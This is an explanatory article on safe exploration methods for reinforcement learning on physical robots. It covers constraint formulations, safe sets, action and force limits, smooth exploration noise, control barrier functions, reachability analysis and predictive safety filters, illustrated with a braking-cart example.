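# Safe Exploration Methods for Reinforcement Learning on Physical Robots

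## Why trial and error on a robot needs safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing harm during those trials. A bad trial in a computer game wastes a few seconds of computing time, but on a robot it can cause a fall, a collision or a broken gearbox. The program still has to try new actions to improve, so engineers limit the risk with methods ranging from simple caps on motor commands to learned failure predictors and training in simulation.

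### Learning by trial and error

A cart is rolling toward a wall at 1 m/s. Its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², and a controller sends it a new command every 0.05 s (20 Hz). The *state* describes the cart's situation at one moment, here its distance from the wall and its speed. The *action* is the command for the next 0.05 s: brake, coast or accelerate. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that an engineer has defined to express the task. For example, the reward could be higher the sooner the cart parks close to the wall. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing an action based on the state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as a map from states to probabilities over actions, so the same state can lead to different actions at different times.

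An *episode* is one run of the task, and a *reset* puts the robot back in a starting state for the next run. The learning algorithm records the states, actions and rewards of each episode and then adjusts the network so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Since those consequences may come much later, many algorithms also learn a *value function*, the expected total reward from a state $s$ onward under a policy $\pi$:

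$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Trial and error works on real robots, and it can be quick. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, without a simulator, under two quite different learning algorithms. Its policy takes in 24 numbers (joint angles and speeds, torso motion and goal direction) and outputs eight joint positions. The reward is how far the robot moved in the desired direction since the last step. That direction reverses when the robot leaves a circle on the floor, which brings it back and spares the researchers most manual resets. The robot is light, built to withstand the wear of exploration, and easy to repair with 3D-printed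 parts, but a heavy arm working next to a person has no such margin for error.

Exploration usually comes from *exploration noise*, random numbers that the algorithm adds to the policy's preferred action. The standard version draws an independent number at every control step. At 20 Hz, that can mean a hard push forward followed 0.05 s later by a hard push back. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports shaky motion from such noise on three real robots and warns that the jerks can damage motors. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone and found that the most slowly varying kind cut the jerkiness of the commands 19-fold. It also carried the gripper further from its starting point, 61 cm on average against 25 cm, and such noise can push a robot into the edges of its workspace. Smoother noise therefore reduces wear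 but does not prevent collisions, and may make them more likely.

The consequences of a single failure vary greatly between robots. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports that a walking robot fell 38 times, sometimes on concrete, and that the only damage was two failures caused by loose screws and glue. Its builders could usually restart it within five seconds. Those falls appear to come from testing trained policies rather than from learning on the robot, where early attempts are much worse.

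### Rewards, costs and budgets

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for a crash. This forces the engineer to decide how many points of task reward a crash is worth, and if the figure is too low, the best-scoring policy is one that crashes. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prefer to separate safety from the task, so that no amount of reward can buy a dangerous action. The standard way to do so is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds a *constraint cost* $c$, often 1 for an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, and a *safety budget* $d$. For episodes of $T$ steps the problem becomes

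$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

The goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost at or below $d$. Because the expectation is an average over many episodes, a single episode can exceed $d$.

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the budget is 0.05. A policy that crashes in one episode out of 25 has an expected cost of 0.04, so it meets the constraint even though it crashes about 20 times over 500 episodes.

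Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Most of the methods for robots use some version of these three:

- Expected total cost, as in the CMDP above.
- A bounded probability of violation. The chance that an episode contains any *violation*, meaning any event that breaks the stated constraint, must stay below some $\delta$.
- A limit at every time step. The cost must stay under its threshold at each step of each episode, with certainty.

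If a crash has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, expected cost equals crash probability. The two can differ when cost accumulates within an episode, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that constraining one is not equivalent to constraining the other. Suppose the cart incurs a cost of 1 for every control step in contact with the wall. One policy brushes the wall for a single step in every episode. Another avoids the wall in 99 episodes, then jams the cart against it for 100 steps, or five seconds, in the hundredth. Both have an average cost of exactly 1 per episode, but the probability of a violation is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second. Which policy is worse depends on whether repeated light touches damage the hardware more than an occasional five-second motor stall, which the average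 cost doesn't measure.

Limiting the expected number of violations also limits the probability of at least one violation, but not the reverse. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that this probability can never exceed the expected number. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of contact can therefore set $d=0.01$. This is safe but can be very conservative, since the policy that jams the cart once in 100 episodes meets the 1% target exactly yet exceeds that budget a hundredfold. The guarantee fails if costs are discounted, because late crashes then count for little. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certain crash at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost.

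A robot that is very likely to satisfy a constraint at each step can still be likely to violate it over a longer run. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks constraints by strength, with hard limits at the top, probabilistic constraints in the middle, and constraints on expected total cost at the bottom, where the method only encourages safety. The probabilistic constraints limit the chance of a violation at each time step. If a robot has a 99.9% chance of satisfying a constraint at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of running for a minute at 20 Hz (1,200 steps) without a violation is about 30%.

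The strictest form of constraint doesn't allow averaging across episodes. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, require total damage in an episode to stay within a fixed allowance with probability one. Their controller tracks the remaining allowance because the right action can depend on how much damage has already happened. If the allowance is set to zero, the constraint becomes a hard limit at every step. A CMDP with $d=0$ is equivalent, since nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are zero with probability one.

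### Safe at the end, or safe all the way through

Each of these constraints applies to a single policy, but training produces a long series of policies, and many algorithms satisfy the constraint only with the last one. Castellano and colleagues point out that the common methods typically reach feasibility only in the limit, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. These transient violations are harmless in a simulator, but on hardware each one is a real crash.

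Safe exploration asks for more. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement as

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every episode } n=0,1,2,\dots$$

where $J_c(\pi_n)$ is the expected total cost of the policy in use during episode $n$. Wendl and colleagues allow poor task performance during learning but no lapse in safety. Even this requirement concerns an average for each policy. If every policy in a 300-episode training run has a 1% chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash somewhere in the run is about 95%. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, take the hard version, in which every interaction with the environment must satisfy the constraint. They also rule out a convenient escape: nobody may halt the experiment just before the crash. A moving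 cart has no pause button.

According to the same paper, safety constraints are unnecessary when a faithful simulator exists, because the policy can learn and crash there before moving to the robot. But such simulators are rare for robots, and a policy that keeps learning on the real machine faces the same safety problem, whatever its earlier training.

### The safe set

A constraint on crashes says nothing about the moment at which a crash becomes unavoidable. For the cart, elementary mechanics gives that moment. Braking at $b=2$ m/s² from $v=1$ m/s takes 0.5 s, or ten control steps, and the distance covered is

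$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{1^2}{2\times 2}=0.25\ \text{m}$$

If the cart is instead 0.2 m from the wall at the same speed, it will hit the wall about 0.28 s later at roughly 0.45 m/s, even under full braking. The recorded constraint cost stays at zero for five more control steps because the cart has not hit anything yet, although the crash is already certain. An algorithm that learns only from recorded violations therefore gets no signal until it is too late to prevent the crash.

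The *safe set* is the set of states from which the robot can keep satisfying its constraints from then on. For the cart moving toward the wall at speed $v$, it contains every distance $x$ with

$$x\ge\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The state at 0.2 m lies outside this set. Terminology varies, however. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses "safe set" for all states that currently break no constraint, which would include the cart at 0.2 m, and "feasible set" for the states from which the system stays safe under a given policy.

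Safety depends on the robot's action as well as its state. At 0.28 m and 1 m/s, the cart is inside the safe set because braking now will stop it in time. If it coasts for one control step, it travels 0.05 m, and the remaining 0.23 m is too short to stop in. Yang, Zheng and Li therefore define their "feasible zone" over pairs of a state and an action. Each pair in the zone must lead to a state where at least one action gives another pair in the zone. Many safe exploration methods amount to estimating such a zone and keeping the robot inside it.

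Safety also depends on the policy, because the inequality above assumes full-strength braking when necessary, and a half-trained network may not provide it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulates a braking vehicle much like the cart and maps the starting states from which the policy avoids a crash. After ten training iterations, this region was small, and fast starts ended in collisions. After 10,000, it included nearly every state from which a crash is physically avoidable. An early policy can therefore crash from states in which a competent driver would easily avoid one.

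Legged robots have the same kind of boundary, but no formula as short as $v^2/(2b)$ locates it. A humanoid can be unable to avoid a fall while its body is still well above the floor. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system that monitors a humanoid for states from which it cannot recover and intervenes only then, to limit damage from the fall.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

Suppose the cart is 0.26 m from the wall, moving toward it at 1 m/s, and nobody knows whether the positive or the negative command is the brake. If the first command has the correct sign, the cart stops in time. If it has the wrong sign, the cart speeds up to 1.1 m/s within one control step and then needs 0.30 m to stop, but has only 0.21 m left. Coasting for that step also leaves 0.21 m, and the cart needs 0.25 m to stop. Each possible first action therefore leads to a crash in at least one of the two cases, and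 no data exist yet to tell them apart.

Without prior knowledge, a robot cannot be sure that its first action is safe. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) argues this for a system with two unknown parameters, where no first action is safe for all their possible values. Random exploration adds to the risk because it has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, as *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes. Knowing one safe state is not enough either, since a cart that stands still is safe but learns nothing. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) starts from a set of known safe state-action pairs large enough for the robot to move around in without getting stuck. Yang, Zheng and Li show that to expand such a set, an algorithm must also assume some continuity,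 so that data from inside the set give information about states just outside it.

The initial knowledge can come from several places:

- An engineer's limits. Capping the cart at 0.5 m/s cuts its stopping distance to about 0.06 m. Hand-made constraints need little data, but Yang, Zheng and Li find that they are usually too restrictive and leave the robot little room to learn.
- A physical model, such as the braking formula, together with a bound on its error.
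- Past data, including demonstrations by a human teacher. These help only in the situations they cover, and dangerous situations are often the ones with the fewest records.
- A simulator. Vignola and colleagues combine one with a bound on the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between its behaviour and the real robot's.
- A known safe controller, for example one that always stops the cart half a metre from the wall. Wendl and colleagues fall back on such a cautious *prior policy* whenever the predicted cost threatens the budget.

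Any of this knowledge may be imprecise, and the less precise it is, the more distance the controller must leave for braking. If the engineer knows only that the brakes deliver between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s², the controller must assume 1.6 and start braking at least 0.31 m from the wall. Once braking tests that keep this margin narrow the range to between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s², 0.26 m is enough, and the cart may safely explore closer to the wall. Several methods obtain such ranges from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. The safety guarantee holds only while the true value lies inside the range. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.2 m/s², the cart needs 0.42 m to stop and will hit the wall if the controller starts braking at 0.31 m.

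## Limits on what the robot can be commanded to do

The simplest form of prior knowledge is a limit that an engineer sets before training starts, such as how far an arm may move in one step or how hard a motor may push. These limits apply from the first random command. How much they protect the robot depends on where they are applied between the policy and the motor.

### From the policy to the motor

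Suppose a robot arm is learning to push a plug into a socket. Ten times a second, the policy outputs six numbers, the desired change in the gripper's position and orientation. Software adds this change to the current pose to get a target. A low-level controller compares the target with the measured pose a thousand times a second, computes the force that would pull the gripper toward it, and converts that force into a torque for each joint. The motor electronics then supply the matching currents. An engineer can add a limit at every stage:

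- The size of the action. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, let a Franka arm move at most 1 cm per step along each axis.
- The workspace. When the same arm learns to insert a plug, its gripper must stay in a box that reaches 3 cm to each side of the starting point, 16 cm below it and 1 cm above it.
- The joint angles. Walking robots often get a narrow range of targets around a normal standing pose.
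- The rate of change. A rate limit caps the difference between one command and the next, while a low-pass filter smooths out fast changes and lets slow ones through.
- The torque. A controller from LearnSysLab, a robotics research group, clamps both the final torque and the speed at which it can change.
- An emergency stop, which a person or the robot's own software can trigger.

The manufacturer also sets limits. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists them for joint position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the arm aborts its motion as soon as a command exceeds one. Raw policy outputs would easily exceed these limits. If a joint target jumps by 0.05 rad (about 3°) within a millisecond, the joint would have to move at 50 rad/s, but the limit for the first four joints is 2.62 rad/s. The software between the policy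 and the arm therefore has to spread each policy step over many smaller ones. For an arm, an abort usually just ends the trial, but a legged robot will fall if its motors stop in mid-stride.

### Impedance control and contact force

Tasks such as inserting a plug require contact, so the controller has to limit force as well as motion. *Impedance control* makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the target:

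$$F = k_p\,(x_{\text{ref}}-x)+k_d\,(\dot x_{\text{ref}}-\dot x)$$

Here $x$ is the gripper's position, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the target (or *reference*), $k_p$ is the stiffness of the spring and $k_d$ is the strength of the damper. A dot over a symbol marks a speed.

Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and a half-trained policy sets the target 10 cm below the surface of a table. The gripper stops at the surface, and the spring presses it down with 100 N, roughly the weight of a 10 kg mass. If the controller instead clips the target to within 1 cm of the gripper's current position, the static spring force is at most 1,000 N/m × 0.01 m = 10 N, however deep the policy sets the target.

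A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate. Against 5 N of friction, a spring of 1,000 N/m stops 5 mm short of its target, and one of 200 N/m stops 25 mm short. Low stiffness doesn't guarantee gentle contact either. In *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026), a policy trained with soft springs still held its pose stiffly against pushes. A policy can do this by moving the target further away whenever something displaces the arm. Clipping prevents this by limiting the distance between the arm and the target.

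The damper adds a force that depends on speed. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training robot arms on hardware, give the following bound for a clipping distance $\Delta$ and a control frequency $f$:

$$|F|\le k_p\,\Delta+2\,k_d\,\Delta f$$

The second term covers the worst case, in which the error flips from $+\Delta$ to $-\Delta$ between two control steps. With $\Delta$ = 1 cm and $f$ = 1,000 Hz, that is a relative speed of 20 m/s. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that would give a damping of 45 N·s/m for this stiffness, which makes the bound about 900 N. A real arm cannot reverse that fast. When it presses steadily against a surface, both speeds are near zero and the damper adds almost no force, so 10 N is a good estimate of a sustained push but not a guaranteed limit at every moment.

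Neither term covers the impact itself. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a rigid surface at 0.5 m/s and stops in 5 ms, the average force is 300 N. That force depends on mass, speed and the hardness of the surfaces, so limiting it requires capping the speed or adding padding.

Luo and colleagues clip the target inside the 1,000 Hz loop rather than clipping the policy's action, because fragile parts, such as the pins of an electronic component, tolerate only a very small $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ were 0.1 mm and the policy could move only that far per action at 10 Hz, it would need 100 seconds to reach a socket 10 cm away. Inside the fast loop, the clipped target can advance 0.1 mm at each of the 100 control steps between two actions, or 1 cm per action, as long as the gripper keeps up. When a surface stops the gripper, the target stops advancing too. However, the clip hardly slows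 the arm in free space, so it does little to soften the first impact.

Luo and colleagues commanded the gripper of a real Franka arm into a hard surface and found that clipping kept the target position close to the gripper, while still allowing fast movement through free space. The arm then learned three tasks, starting from 20 human demonstrations each. Training took 20 minutes for inserting a circuit board component, 31 minutes for routing a cable, and 105 minutes for the two policies that moved an object between two bins and back. The arm succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Luo and colleagues call the clipping crucial for contact tasks, but they compare their learner with policies that imitate demonstrations, not with the same learner without clipping. The results therefore show that the arm can learn with this limit in place, but they don't measure how much damage the limit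 prevents.

Luo and Xu released the controller separately in *SERL Franka Controllers*. An example script in the documentation of ROS, a widely used set of robot software, sets the clipping distance to 5 mm. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, this would cap the static force at 5 N. Other groups have adopted the same idea. For example, UTIAS DSL's *Available controllers* includes a very stiff controller that relies on a tightly clipped error for safety.

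### Exploration noise that does not shake the robot

A cap on the size of each command does not stop independent exploration noise from reversing the commands many times a second. With this noise, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\mu(s_t)+\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu(s_t)$ is the action that the policy prefers. Much of the motion caused by the random numbers cancels out. If each number shifts an arm by about 1 cm, 20 independent shifts typically add up to only 4.5 cm, while the same shift repeated 20 times moves the arm 20 cm. The robot therefore shakes a lot but explores little.

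*Generalized state-dependent exploration* (gSDE), the method of *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the random number with a random function of the state:

$$a_t=\mu(s_t)+\theta_\epsilon\,z(s_t)$$

The vector $z(s_t)$ contains the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer, and $\theta_\epsilon$ is a matrix of random weights that the algorithm redraws only every $n$ steps. Between redraws, the same state gets the same noise and similar states get similar noise, so the action changes smoothly as the robot moves. With $n=1$, the motion is as jerky as with independent noise. If $n$ is as long as an episode, the motion is smoothest, but the robot explores too little in each episode. On four simulated walking tasks, actions were between 15% and 33% less jumpy with $n=8$ than with independent noise, and rewards were similar.

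The clearest hardware evidence comes from a flexible robot neck that four tendons pull into position. The controller sent 30 commands per second, kept every tendon force between 10 and 40 N, and allowed changes of at most 5 N per command. Even so, the researchers had to cut short the run with independent noise because the rapid force changes made the tendons rub on their bearings and would have broken them. With gSDE, the neck trained for two hours and learned to follow a test trajectory with an average error below 3 mm.

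A low-pass filter also made training on the neck possible, but the finished policy was almost twice as jittery as the one from gSDE. Filters can slow learning because the robot's motion then depends on earlier commands that the policy may not observe. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) measured this slowdown in a simulated quadruped.

The gSDE paper also reports training two other robots without a simulator or a filter. A quadruped learned to walk in about eight hours of interaction spread over several days, and a radio-controlled car learned to drive around a track in less than 30 minutes. Episodes ended when the quadruped fell or when the car's safety driver intervened.

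### A quadruped that learns in a small range of poses

*A Walk in the Park* shows how much a well-chosen range of actions can help. The robot is an A1, a commercial quadruped with three motors per leg. Twenty times a second, its policy outputs a target angle $q^*$ for each of the 12 joints. The target must lie within 0.2 rad of a nominal crouching pose for the first joint of each leg and within 0.4 rad for the other two. A controller converts it into a torque:

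$$\tau=K_p\,(q^*-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

This again acts as a spring and damper, but at each joint. The narrow range of targets also limits the torque, because a joint inside a range of ±0.4 rad is at most 0.8 rad from its target.

The robot learned to walk from scratch, with all training on the real machine. Smith and colleagues repeated the training four times on flat ground covered with foam tiles, and each run took about 20 minutes. The robot then learned just as quickly, again from scratch, on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. In simulation, the same algorithm made no progress when the robot could use the full range of every joint.

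The nominal pose also mattered. The pose that worked in simulation led to more failures on hardware, so Smith and colleagues switched to one with the legs bent more. The robot still fell despite these measures. Whenever its body tilted by more than 30°, the episode ended and a separate policy, trained earlier, put the robot back on its feet.

A range that suits a beginner can hold back a better walker. Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, therefore let the range widen during training. Their method, APRL, does not clip the action. Instead, it trains the policy to maximise

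$$Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_i\max(0,\ |a_i|-\epsilon)$$

where $Q$ is the predicted future reward, $\epsilon$ is the current limit, and $\sigma=10$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The limit grows by a small amount at every step. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the robot's next state. If its error exceeds a threshold, the method cuts the limit by 10% and starts widening it again from there. The robot thus gets more freedom where its motion is predictable and less when, for example, the ground changes.

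Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real Go1 quadruped, with about 80 minutes of training each. The robot learned faster with the fixed range but then levelled off at 0.44 m/s, while with the growing range it reached 0.62 m/s. The growing-range method also resets its networks periodically, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. But a simulated robot with the fixed range could not get past about 0.5 m/s either, which suggests that the fixed range limited the speed. Without any limit, the real robot moved so violently that the researchers could not collect even a small amount of data.

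The policy trained with growing limits was also about twice as fast as the one with a fixed range on grass and on a ramp, and almost four times as fast on a mattress. The exception was a test in which the researchers froze one leg joint. The fixed-range policy did much better in that test until the other policy had trained for a few more minutes.

The soft penalty seems to matter. In simulation, clipping actions at the same growing limits caused more falls than penalising them. Widening the limits on a fixed schedule that ignored prediction errors also caused more falls. However, the prediction error rises only after something unexpected has happened, and a fall that the network predicts accurately does not shrink the limits. Smith and colleagues state that their method is not a proper safety mechanism and that its remaining falls could be a more serious problem for larger robots. *SLowRL*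 (2026) instead limits how much training can change the policy, using low-rank updates, which adjust a network through a small number of extra parameters.

### Rules built around one demonstration

For robot arms, a demonstrated path can serve as the limit. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches the training and takes over when the arm gets into trouble. Liu and colleagues' method, AutoSERL, runs on top of SERL and replaces that person with three geometric rules and a single demonstration.

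The first rule keeps the gripper near the demonstrated path. At each step, the program finds the point closest to the gripper on a section of the path that slides forward over time. If that point is more than 20 mm away and is not behind the gripper, a motion planner moves the gripper to within 5 mm of it.

The second rule deals with jams. If the gripper has made less than 5 mm of progress along the path in 20 steps while near the object, the planner takes it back to a safe point. The arm then replays the demonstrated motion from there until it is in stable contact with the object.

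The last rule permanently switches off the other two once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions. Without it, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked and then declined, because the policy came to depend on the corrections.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on two real arms and six tasks, including plug insertion, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training per task, it succeeded in all 50 trials of every task. With the same training time and 20 demonstrations, SERL alone succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on one task, 6 on another and none on the other four. AutoSERL needed no more time than HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. The learned policy could also be more efficient than the demonstration, in one case taking 54 steps instead of 99.

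These figures measure success, not safety, since Liu and colleagues do not report collisions or contact forces. Protection from obstacles depends on the demonstration having kept a safe distance from them. The arm can hit an obstacle less than 20 mm from the path before the first rule takes effect, and the program has no information about obstacles added after the demonstration. The rules can also create problems. When the researchers removed only the jam rule, the method did worse than plain SERL, because following the path sometimes led the arm into positions where it was nearly stuck and had no help getting out.

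### Where fixed limits fail

Most of these limits apply to one command at a time, but safety depends on the state that a series of commands produces. The cart that coasts at 1 m/s when it is 0.28 m from the wall crashes without breaking any limit on speed or acceleration. A quadruped can fall while every joint target stays within its permitted range. During early tests of *A Walk in the Park*, the real robot learned to dive forward onto its head because the reward counted a fast fall as forward speed. The researchers solved this by correcting the reward rather than the joint limits.

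Tighter limits reduce risk but can exclude the best behaviour, as they did for the quadruped stuck at 0.44 m/s. A workspace box has the same drawback. An arm that is allowed to move only 3 cm cannot reach a socket that has been moved 4 cm to the side, however long it trains.

One remedy is to let the limit depend on the state. Franka Robotics does this for the speed of a joint as it approaches its mechanical stop:

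$$\dot q_{\max}(q)=\min\Big(\dot q_{\text{nom}},\ \max\big(0,\ \sqrt{2b\,(q_{\text{stop}}-q)}-c\big)\Big)$$

The square root is the cart's braking formula solved for speed, with $b$ as the deceleration and $c$ as a safety margin. The arm's first joint may turn at its full 2.62 rad/s until it is about 0.9 rad from the stop. The limit falls to 1.24 rad/s at 0.3 rad and reaches zero about 2° before the stop. For users who prefer fixed limits, Franka Robotics suggests values that reduce this joint's range by about a fifth and its speed by about a quarter, even where full speed would be harmless.

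This calculation is easy because the danger depends only on the joint's speed and its distance from the stop. For a walking robot, the calculation would have to include every joint's angle and speed, the body's tilt and the ground's friction, which requires a model of the whole robot.

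## Filters that correct unsafe actions using a model

A *safety filter* uses a model of the robot to check each action before the motors receive it. The policy proposes an action $u_{\text{policy}}$, the model predicts its consequence, and the filter passes on the nearest action that keeps the robot in the safe set:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(s,u)\in\mathcal S$$

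Here $f(s,u)$ is the predicted next state and $\mathcal S$ is the safe set. A safe proposed action passes through unchanged. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, stress that the filter does not depend on the policy proposing the actions. The same filter can therefore guard an untrained network or a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot motion.

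A filter has to predict more than one step ahead. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues proposed a *safety layer* that learns from recorded data how an action changes each constraint value, assuming the effect is linear, and computes the smallest correction with a short formula. It needs no physical model. But Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that such layers only try to prevent violations in the next time step. With the cart at a distance of 0.2 m and moving at 1 m/s, such a layer would predict a distance of about 0.15 m and approve any command, although a crash is already certain.

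### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The filter accepts an action only if it satisfies the barrier condition

$$\dot h(s,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s)$$

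$h$ may decrease no faster than a rate proportional to its current value. This limit approaches zero as $h$ does, so the state never crosses the boundary. For many robots, the condition is linear in the action, so finding the nearest permitted action is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under linear conditions. A computer can solve a small quadratic program at every control step.

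For the cart, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h=x-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If $a$ is the commanded acceleration toward the wall, then $\dot h=-v\,(1+a/b)$, and the barrier condition becomes

$$a\ \le\ b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

When the cart is 0.30 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, $h$ is 0.05 m. With $b$ = 2 m/s² and $\alpha$ = 10 per second, the upper limit on acceleration is −1 m/s², so if the policy's command is to accelerate, the filter brakes at half strength instead. At the same speed, the filter would allow every command up to 2 m/s² at 0.45 m, allow coasting but not speeding up at 0.35 m, and require full braking at 0.25 m.

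A larger $\alpha$ lets the cart get closer before the filter corrects its action. With $\alpha$ = 20 per second, the cart may still coast at 0.30 m. A controller running at 20 Hz cannot let it coast any closer, because one step of coasting from there uses up the remaining 0.05 m.

The hard part is finding a suitable $h$. The distance $x$ alone does not work, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the current command cannot change immediately. Suppose $h=4x-v$ instead, which limits the speed to four times the distance. At 0.25 m and 1 m/s, this $h$ is zero and the condition requires braking at 4 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though full braking would stop the cart just in time.

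In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026), Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues study this conflict between safety conditions and actuator limits. They derive tests that show in advance where a solution exists, but only for linear systems. For nonlinear robots with limited motors, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes constructing a valid barrier function as the main difficulty of the approach.

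### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Instead of relying on an engineer to find $h$, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set as the solution of a game. One player is the controller. The other is a disturbance that stands for wind, friction and errors in the model, and it always pushes in the worst direction within a fixed bound. If $l(s)$ is the current distance to the nearest constraint, the value of the game is

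$$V(s)=\max_{\text{controller}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ l(s_t)$$

This is the smallest margin the robot will ever have under the best control and the worst disturbance. The safe set contains every state where $V$ is zero or more. For the cart without disturbances, $V$ equals the $h$ above, because full braking from 1 m/s at 0.30 m from the wall leaves a margin of 0.05 m. If a disturbance can push the cart toward the wall at up to 0.4 m/s², full braking slows the cart at only 1.6 m/s² in the worst case. The same state is then unsafe because the cart needs 0.31 m to stop and has only 0.30 m.

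A computer solves the game on a grid that covers all states, working backward from those that violate a constraint. With 100 points per dimension, the cart's position and speed need 10,000 grid points. A quadrotor whose full state has 13 dimensions would need $10^{26}$. Schoellig and colleagues therefore contrast reachability, which finds nearly the largest possible safe set but needs a lot of computation in advance, with barrier functions, which are easier to obtain but usually cover only part of that set. Both methods are fast to use once this preparation is done.

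Researchers usually handle the scaling problem by analysing a smaller model. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) did this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* for a real quadrotor that learned in flight. Their model had only two dimensions, altitude and vertical speed, and a separate controller kept the quadrotor stable sideways. The filter therefore protected it from hitting the floor and the ceiling, which were 2.8 m apart, but not the walls. Researchers can also split a large system into loosely connected parts, or approximate $V$ with a neural network, although the network does not give the exact solution.

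In the first test, Fisac and colleagues set all the policy's weights to zero and started training with the quadrotor in mid-air. The target altitude alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and the safe set allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. Under the untrained policy, the quadrotor fell until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the policy could climb toward the target without the filter's help. The quadrotor never crashed, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target, with the filter intervening only during fast descents.

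This is direct evidence of safe exploration on hardware, with a policy that would have crashed within about a second on its own. However, the paper reports individual flights rather than a crash rate, and the learning task had few parameters.

### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* avoids computing the whole safe set. At each step it searches for a plan of $T$ actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends somewhere known to be safe:

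$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\ \|u_0-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,u_i),\quad g(s_i,u_i)\le 0,\quad s_T\in\mathcal S_f$$

The function $g$ expresses the constraints along the planned trajectory. The terminal set $\mathcal S_f$ can be small and simple, as long as a known controller can keep the robot inside it. The robot carries out only the first action and then plans again.

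For the cart, the terminal set could be all states in which it is stationary in front of the wall. When the cart is 0.30 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². One step later, the cart would be less than 0.25 m from the wall at 1.1 m/s and would need 0.30 m to stop, so no plan could reach the terminal set. If it coasts for that step instead, ten steps of full braking will still stop it at the wall. The filter therefore changes the command to coasting, which is less cautious than the barrier function with $\alpha$ = 10 per second.

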